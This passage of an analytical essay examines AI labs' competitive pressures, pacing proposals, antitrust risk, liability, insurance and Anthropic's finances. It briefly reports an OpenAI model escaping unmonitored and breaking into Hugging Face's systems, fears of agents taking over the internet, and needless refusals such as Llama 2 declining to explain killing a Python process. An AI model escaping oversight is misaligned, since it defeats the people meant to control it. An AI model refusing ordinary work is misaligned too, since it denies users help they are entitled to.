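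The framework allows OpenAI to make the change only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from reducing its safeguards quietly or lowering them all the way to its competitor's level. But the least careful lab can still set the standard that OpenAI has to beat. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to meet, because once one unguarded model is available, a second may add little risk. Under another passage, OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already create when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release.

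Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. There is a respectable argument for it, though. If anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, a lab that keeps its strictest filters loses customers and protects hardly anybody. The clause also only permits OpenAI to lower safeguards, and is not evidence that the company has ever used it to do so.

The framework remained in use well into 2026. OpenAI said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written for European law, that it would keep using and developing the first. In August it announced a rewrite of the first framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to the Hugging Face breach and to the discovery that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied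 the existing framework to Astra. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to document their safety arguments before continuing certain training runs, and said a framework for this was still being prepared.

The August announcement is also some evidence against the view that labs never accept costs their competitors avoid. OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. By Constantin's account, this uses roughly 20% more computing power, so a competitor without it could train more cheaply. But OpenAI did so after one of its own models, which it had underestimated and therefore left unmonitored, escaped and broke into another company's systems.

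Anthropic has also made its restraint depend more on others. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment in its safety framework to pause unilaterally. Some months later, its research institute said in an essay that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the institute's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. The institute added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

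In race-model terms, Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one. That can be an improvement, because a competitor gains nothing by matching a lab that will stop regardless, but may gain by slowing down if this makes the other lab slow down too. However, a conditional promise restrains nobody until the labs can check on each other. Felstead also points out that each lab may believe itself more careful than the rest and so conclude that it should keep going. A lab racing purely for money could give the same explanation as Anthropic, so the explanation is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

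Even without the old commitment, Anthropic announced in November that it was delaying the training of its next model, so competition evidently doesn't rule out every unilateral delay.

### Slowing down together

If labs rush mainly because they expect others to, the natural remedy is for all of them to slow down at once, which is the idea behind pacing. Amodei wrote in September that he had come to favour pacing because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as models began to help build their successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

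Pacing, as he describes it, would not stop training or technical progress. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He argued that by 2026 even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan includes the outside evaluators that Anthropic had promised to admit, coordination among labs in democratic countries with government help, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

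In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law to put more of this into effect. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei again rejected an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable.

He also described in more detail how one lab can influence the others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This could work well for practices that researchers care about and that cost little, but recruits seem less likely to persuade a competitor to give up months of sales.

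Other labs quickly endorsed the September plan. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the direction correct. Meta was not among the four companies. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Such statements are easy to make, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose.

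Altman's emphasis differs somewhat. He supports independent auditors and shared standards, but Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that he also warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands and said that pacing doesn't mean stopping. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. He said these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In the accompanying post, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI still maintains that building smarter AI is imperative, and that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

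Any joint limit needs a measure that all labs can apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a more capable model generally has a lower score. A lab can calculate this single number before releasing a model, but it is only indirectly related to danger. Further training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab might respect the limit and still build something dangerous.

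Competition from abroad limits how much the American labs could slow down. Amodei accepted that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. The competition is then between countries rather than companies, and China has not promised to slow down.

### What antitrust law allows

Labs that agree to slow down also risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. As Felstead explains, these normally include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement.

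Even a court that agreed to weigh the benefits might refuse to count safety among them. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI may be different, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But testing this would require a lab's lawyers to recommend years of litigation, with triple damages if the lab lost.

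The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others stop work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the problem. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between. The commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

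In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that companies should not run "afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the consumers say the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions, but they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

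Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are false. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies understood the risk and the later statements as proof that they went ahead anyway. These statements don't establish that the labs agreed on a particular speed or slowed down at all.

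A law requiring every lab to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because complying with a statute is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but thinks it unlikely soon, and suggests clearer guidance from the antitrust authorities in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that if labs can see each other's progress, each may hold back without any contract because it expects the others to respond. The evaluators would help labs see that progress, although a regulator might also object to them if they passed commercially useful information between competitors.

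### Critics of pacing

Some critics think the proposals ask for far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei's strategy works only if good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, a claim Amodei asserts more than he argues for. If even the most careful lab's standards are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, then getting competitors to copy those standards does little to make up for pushing them to race harder. He adds that a lab can also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further and make the most advanced AI illegal.

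Others oppose a slowdown altogether. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who argued that it would let China catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. His challenge is a fair test of sincerity only if a lab can slow down alone without serious loss. A lab in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe would fail the test even if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down.

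Some people who don't want faster AI also suspect the labs of self-interest. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, support safety talks between labs but call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Labs that agree to spend less on the race could keep more of their income, and a rule that only large companies can afford to follow would protect them from newcomers. This conflict is hard to avoid in the race model. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge, which would leave customers with fewer companies to choose from and give those companies more power.

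## The view that labs guard against the wrong harms

On this view, even a careful lab can spend most of its effort on the wrong dangers, because labs work hardest to prevent harms that people would notice, blame on them and punish soon. If a chatbot insults a celebrity, anyone can post a screenshot with the product's name on it, and the company may have to apologise the same day. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, the harm might come years later, and investigators might never learn that a model was involved.

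Managers also have little to show for preventing a rare disaster. Suppose a precaution would eliminate a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of disaster. A manager who skips it for ten years has about a 99% chance of seeing no disaster and can then point to the money saved, while one who pays for it usually cannot prove that it achieved anything.

Lawsuits could correct this by making labs pay for harm to strangers. But in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish two ways the threat of a lawsuit can fail. The person responsible may not be caught, which weakens the penalty for hidden harms of any size, or may be unable to pay, which weakens it for very large harms even when everybody knows who caused them.

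### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that somebody with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, because a court cannot collect more. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, even though it would have chosen a safer option if it had to pay for all the harm. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

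In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* is the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

A company that cares only about its average profit, and whose assets *y* are smaller than *h*, instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*.

Spending another dollar on care benefits society as long as it reduces the expected harm by more than a dollar. The company counts only the fraction *y*/*h* of that reduction, where *y* is its assets and *h* is the harm, so it stops spending sooner. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all.

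Suppose a precaution costs a lab $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points. Society gains $1 billion a year in expectation, twice the cost. But a lab that can pay only $130 billion in damages saves just $130 million in expectation, so it declines on financial grounds. The $130 billion is close to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimated Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. Even if Anthropic had kept all of the $81.3 billion from its share sale the next month, it would save only about $212 million. The victims might also collect less than the lab's full assets, which they would have to share with its other creditors.

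The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that this makes the problem less severe, because a careful company escapes liability. Suppose the precaution lowers the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%, and courts regard it as proper care. By taking it, the lab avoids a 0.5% chance of losing $130 billion, an expected loss of $650 million, so it pays the $500 million. If the initial chance were only 0.2%, the precaution would save the lab just $260 million in expected losses, and the lab would decline it. The rule also works only if a lab can tell in advance what a court will consider proper care, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

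### Why a high valuation helps

A lab's owners can lose much more than its cash. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). If a catastrophe would wipe out all of that value, a precaution that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves the owners an expected $965 million. They should want the lab to pay for the precaution if it costs less than that.

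| Whose loss counts | Loss if the disaster happens | Expected saving | Pay $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1,000 billion | $1,000 million | Yes |
| A lab that can pay $130 billion | $130 billion | $130 million | No |
| Owners who lose a $965 billion stake | $965 billion | $965 million | Yes |
| Owners who lose half of that stake | $482.5 billion | $482.5 million | No |

This is a serious objection to the view that labs neglect large harms. Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so its owners had even more to lose than the victims in the example.

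The last row shows one weakness in the objection. Investors who expect the company to recover, or who think nobody would trace the disaster to it, might refuse to pay for the precaution. Some disasters would also cost more than any company is worth. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $10 billion to society but only $1.5 billion to owners with $1.5 trillion at stake, so the owners would refuse a precaution that cost $2 billion.

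Valuations also change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That fall cut the company's value by roughly $260 billion in a few hours, twice what the lab in the example could pay. A lab that fell behind its competitors could lose much more, which would remove much of its reason to be careful.

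Damages cannot deter anyone from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. But the managers would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the company's assets. Amodei presumably feels this strongly, since by Nolan's account he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The race models address whether such a motive is strong enough to outweigh competition.

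### What insurers will cover

Insurance can cover harm that exceeds a company's assets, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy enough of it. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For a lab with $130 billion that faced a $1 trillion harm, the share would be 87%.

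A lab that wanted that much insurance probably couldn't get it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that covering a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", and that insurers might also lack the expertise to do it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company admitted its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

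*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was less than 1/600 of the harm in the example. It also reports that insurance for the company's directors was becoming more expensive and that Anthropic had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Such promises give a lab a reason to protect the companies it does business with, but a stranger harmed by a model has no contract to rely on.

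OpenAI had similar trouble. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that the company could not buy as much insurance against new AI risks as it might need to cover potential lawsuits. EconoFact, which recounts this, adds that some AI companies considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. Self-insurance could help a company pay an ordinary claim, but it brings in no new outside money and gives no insurer a reason to inspect the lab.

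Insurers also became warier of businesses that use AI. In late 2025 W. R. Berkley and other American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London instead began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers companies' losses when an AI tool malfunctions. Such cover suits frequent, modest errors, which insurers can learn to price, but offers little protection against a catastrophe.

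Insurance against cyberattacks had similar problems at first. In October 2025 Semafor called it a roadmap, because insurers had adapted to heavy early losses by raising premiums, narrowing their cover and using more data. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify how careful its customers were. The second account is more worrying for frontier AI. Narrower cover keeps insurers solvent by leaving the largest losses to others, and past claims reveal little about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

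### Needless refusals and silence

Fear of embarrassment can make a model less useful without making anyone safer. Suppose a filter causes a million needless refusals, and each one wastes $20 worth of a user's time and loses the lab 10 cents in sales. Users lose $20 million and the lab loses $100,000. If the filter saves the lab $200,000 in bad publicity, the lab profits even if the filter prevents no other harm. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, became known for this kind of caution. It could refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

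Competition limits the problem when the people a model refuses to help are valuable customers, as Anthropic's looser safeguards of September 2026 suggest. People on a free plan can complain, but they have less influence because the lab loses little if they leave.

Frequent refusals also give the public almost no evidence of how well a lab protects against rare harms. A lab could train its chatbot to decline every offensive joke and still leave a more capable model unmonitored on its own computers. OpenAI made a mistake of this kind before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic has told investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. It also told them that misbehaviour there could undermine the work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Customers would not see this misbehaviour, so they could not publicise it.

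The same fear can discourage labs from publishing what they find. If a lab reports that its model nearly helped a tester make a weapon, other labs can look for the same fault, but a future plaintiff can use the report to prove that the lab knew about the danger. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A lab could avoid creating such evidence by not running the test, but then its own staff would not know about the danger either.

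### Risks to investors and risks to the public

Anthropic's warnings were unusually extensive for a company selling shares. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and calls the risks the wildest in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz expected more from a company with Anthropic's views and thought it had played down the danger. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering.

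Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects more to the point of view of Anthropic's prospectus than to its length. He accepts that it covers catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents, but says it treats them only as risks to the company. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. He found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise.

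He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to other people. It would explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that investors need this information too, because a product whose benefits depend on poor oversight may eventually cost them money.

The complaint is a little unfair, because the legal purpose of a prospectus is to inform investors. Some of Chakravorti's examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, also have no clear connection with Anthropic. But Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts but not the results.

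The difference in point of view is clearest in Anthropic's discussion of its own caution. EconoTimes reports that the company may delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests show it needs more work, and that it warns investors this could hurt its competitive position. For the public, the delay would be a protection, and the greater risk would be that competition leads the company not to delay.

### Making labs pay before a catastrophe

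Several reforms could make labs take into account harms too large for them to pay for. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The lab would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

In the earlier example, the lab ignores $870 billion of the $1 trillion harm because it could never pay it. At a 0.1% chance per year, the ignored harm averages $870 million a year. Suppose the same fault also has a 2% chance per year of causing a smaller accident that costs $1 billion. Courts could make up the difference by adding $43.5 billion ($870 million divided by 0.02) to the damages for the smaller accident. If the precaution prevents both events, it now saves the lab an expected $1.02 billion or so a year, so the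 lab pays the $500 million for it.

The method works only if warning accidents are common enough. If the smaller accident had a yearly chance of 0.2%, the extra damages would have to be $435 billion, which the lab could not pay either. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and a tenfold error would change the penalty tenfold. In addition, the U.S. Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and in this example they are more than 40 times as large.

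Weil and others also favour compulsory insurance. If the law made the lab insure against the whole $1 trillion, and the insurer could check whether the lab took the precaution, taking it would lower the lab's premium by about $1 billion. But if the insurer couldn't check, a fully insured lab would pay the same premium either way and would have no financial reason to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside labs could therefore make insurance more useful, if insurers could see their findings.

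A good insurer might do more for safety than the labs would do for themselves. LawAI, a research institute, compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to consider their benefit, whereas an insurer that covers most of the street does. Similarly, a company that insured several labs might pay for safety research that no single lab would fund.

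The shortage of insurance cover remains the main difficulty. If nobody sells a trillion-dollar policy, a law requiring one would amount to a ban on frontier AI. A $50 billion requirement would be easier to meet, but it would raise the lab's saving in the example from $130 million to only $180 million, even if the insurer could check the precaution.

Shavell's 1986 paper also considers other remedies. Governments could require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude companies that can pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. For frontier AI, it would favour the richest labs. Courts could hold parent companies liable, which would matter most for a lab like xAI, whose parent, SpaceX, has assets of its own. Safety regulation doesn't depend on a company's wealth, but officials must know which precautions to require. Criminal penalties could deter managers who have little fear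 of bankruptcy.

### Whether avoiding small failures prevents large ones

A more optimistic reply is that labs need no separate motive to prevent catastrophes, because the habits that prevent small failures also prevent large ones. A lab that wants to avoid a scandal needs people who test its models, records of what the models do, and a way to switch them off quickly, all of which would help in a more serious emergency. Small failures can also reveal a fault while it is still easy to fix.

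Aviation offers some support for this. American pilots and other staff can confidentially report mistakes and near misses, so the industry learns from events in which nobody was hurt. CSIS, a Washington research centre, recommends that the federal government build an AI incident database modelled on that system, and calls it the cheapest of its four proposals. If reports were confidential, labs would also have less reason to fear that they would be used against them in a lawsuit.

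But the habits carry over only when small and large failures have similar causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken the refinery's falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Preventing falls and cuts had little to do with preventing an explosion. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it judged its safety by how seldom its chatbot offended anyone. A model that escapes a test environment and does little damage is a much better warning, because a more capable model could escape in the same way. OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face breach is consistent with this reply.

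## How much financial strain a frontier lab could survive

A lab with enough cash to operate for several years can apologise for a failure, fix the fault and hold back its next release, but a lab about to miss a payment may have to sell whatever it has ready. A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, which can happen while its products are popular and its shares are still valuable.

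### From lost customers to insolvency

A lab's revenue could fall if its model deleted files at several large companies and other customers who pay by use sent their work to a competitor. Revenue could also fall without any scandal if customers decided that AI costs too much. In June, Altman called companies' worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios. The consultancy Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Losing a few large customers could hurt a lab. Rijo reports that about 250 of Anthropic's customers had each brought in $10 million or more over the previous year.

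If Anthropic's revenue fell, it would still have to pay for computing. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, so a delay in opening a data centre also postpones the bill. If Anthropic had lost 30% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and none of its costs had fallen, its operating loss would have been about $5.7 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

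If the losses went on long enough, the lab would miss a payment. That could lead to further defaults through cross-default clauses, which let a creditor declare a default when the borrower fails to meet an obligation to someone else. Creditors want these clauses so they don't have to wait while another creditor collects what is left. According to Mills, Anthropic has warned that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, which might force it to repay debts early and put its access to computing at risk.

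Suppose a lab has $20 billion in cash, owes a supplier $1 billion this month, and has $40 billion of loans that aren't due for years. It refuses to pay the supplier because of a dispute. If the lenders can then demand immediate repayment, the lab needs $41 billion, more than twice its cash, even though it could easily have paid the supplier. In practice, lenders often waive a default because they would recover less if the borrower collapsed, but they usually ask for higher interest or more control in return.

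A lab that loses computing capacity has to serve its customers more slowly or train its next model with less of it. Researchers paid partly in shares earn less as the share price falls, and competitors are keen to hire them. Anthropic takes away a special class of voting shares from employees who join a competitor, but those shares carry no right to money, so losing them would deter few people. With fewer researchers and less computing power, the lab's next model is likely to be worse, and more customers leave.

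Anthropic could also lose computing capacity without missing a payment. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX supplies capacity under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Notice could come as early as January 2027, and all of that capacity could be gone by the end of May, before its replacement arrives. SpaceX owns xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and could slow Anthropic down just when it was struggling. But SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year unless it found another customer.

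### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is far from missing a payment. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count. Its cash flow for the first half of that year was a positive $3.9 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion it reported for the same period was almost entirely an accounting effect. Investors held notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, Anthropic recorded the notes as a larger liability.

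In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The company blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

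Anthropic's finances improved quickly because its revenue outgrew the computing it had already agreed to buy. Using the company's prospectus, Zinner (2026) calculated in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. If revenue fell, the company's finances would worsen, because the bills would not fall with it.

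The short-term contracts show the opposite risk, which is buying too little computing power. Anthropic admits it has underestimated its needs before, and a lab that runs short must either rent at a high price or turn customers away. In December 2025 Amodei said the company planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand was weak. If those forecasts were accurate, demand would fall short of the plan about one time in ten. The chance of insolvency would be lower, because the company has cash to cover a shortfall. But nobody has a long record of forecasting demand for AI, and Anthropic has signed many more contracts since then.

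On November 10, Anthropic raised its total for future spending commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The new total is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

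Anthropic may never have to pay some of its AI commitments. About $213.8 billion is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Some of that spending, for instance, depends on a supplier finding finance or a site. But by Cape Fear Advisors' estimate, only about $4.3 billion of the conditional spending was due by September 2027, so these terms would offer little relief if a crisis came soon.

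Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion. The shares sold at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 the company had given two days before trading began. Under that earlier plan, Anthropic was selling 97% of the shares and existing holders 3%. If the final split was similar, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, which would bring its cash to roughly $210 billion.

### A stress test

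A simple calculation shows how long that money might last:

months of survival = cash / (monthly payments + other monthly costs − monthly revenue).

The inputs below are partly estimates, and the result is an illustration, not a forecast.

- **Payments.** The $70.7 billion due in the first year averages $5.9 billion a month.
- **Revenue.** The third-quarter rate was about $5.7 billion a month. A 30% fall would reduce it to $4.0 billion.
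- **Other costs.** Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting the donation charges, and assuming that computing again took 55% of revenue, leaves about $2.1 billion a month for salaries and everything else.

If revenue held steady, the lab would lose $2.3 billion a month, and the $131 billion it had before the share sale would last 57 months. If revenue fell 30%, the lab would lose $4.0 billion a month, and the money would last 33 months.

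Those figures are too optimistic because the payments grow. After the first year, Anthropic has to pay another $380.9 billion by the end of 2030, or about $9.8 billion a month. The next table uses the lower payment for twelve months and the higher one after that, and adds two harsher cases.

| Revenue from the start of the test | Months with $131 billion | Months with $210 billion |
|---|---|---|
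| Steady at $5.7 billion a month | 29 | 41 |
| 30% lower | 23 | 33 |
| 60% lower | 19 | 27 |
| None | 15 | 22 |

If Anthropic lost all its customers at once, it could still pay its bills for well over a year, provided no creditor demanded early repayment. Ordinary losses would take years to exhaust its cash, so a sudden failure would have to come from creditors invoking default clauses or from a loss of computing capacity.

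Steady revenue isn't enough either. After the first year, Anthropic would need about $11.9 billion a month to cover its costs, roughly twice what it earned in the third quarter. Kahn reported that the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Two more quarters of growth at the third-quarter rate would be enough, even though that rate was lower than the previous quarter's. But a lab growing that fast will probably hire more people and sign more contracts, which will raise its costs. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has ordered.

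A price war could do as much damage as a scandal. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to lower its prices. If competitors forced it to cut them by 30% and customers used the models just as much, its revenue would fall by 30%, but it would still need the same computing capacity to serve them. A lab that instead lost 30% of its usage could use the spare capacity for research or perhaps rent it out.

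The test leaves out several ways to save cash. Anthropic could end the SpaceX agreements itself, which would save the equivalent of more than half the average monthly payment in the first year. Broadcom also makes chips and leases them to an Anthropic subsidiary. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unusual agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent.

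This help becomes more expensive when Anthropic most needs it. The notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" under the contract. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. After five years, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion at the normal rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

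The most useful way to judge a release delay is to compare its cost with the lab's available cash. In the earlier example, a month of extra testing cost a lab of Anthropic's size $570 million in revenue, which is less than 0.3% of the $210 billion available. A single such delay wouldn't bring Anthropic noticeably closer to insolvency, so its managers can't reasonably justify skipping a test by saying that the company might otherwise go bankrupt. The pressure to grow is real, but it acts over years, and a lab can make up a missed month of growth later if its next model is good.

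### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential, so outsiders must rely on statements by its executives and on press reports, many of them old for this industry. In November 2025, Altman wrote that the company expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had given investors a lower target for computing spending, about $600 billion by 2030. CNBC also reported that OpenAI had $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and burned about $8 billion in cash.

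Altman's larger spending figure probably included plans that OpenAI could still change, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion consists of contracts and leases. OpenAI may therefore be able to cut back more than its headlines suggested.

At the end of March, OpenAI announced that it had secured $122 billion from investors and was earning about $2 billion a month. If it spent the $600 billion evenly over five years, computing would cost $10 billion a month. With no other costs and no revenue growth, the new money would cover the gap between computing costs and revenue for about 15 months. This is not an estimate of when OpenAI might run out of money, because its spending would start lower and rise later, and its revenue has had time to grow since March. But it suggests that in the spring OpenAI depended more on rapid growth and further fundraising than Anthropic did in the autumn. Because OpenAI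 has postponed its share sale, it also has to raise any new money privately or by borrowing.

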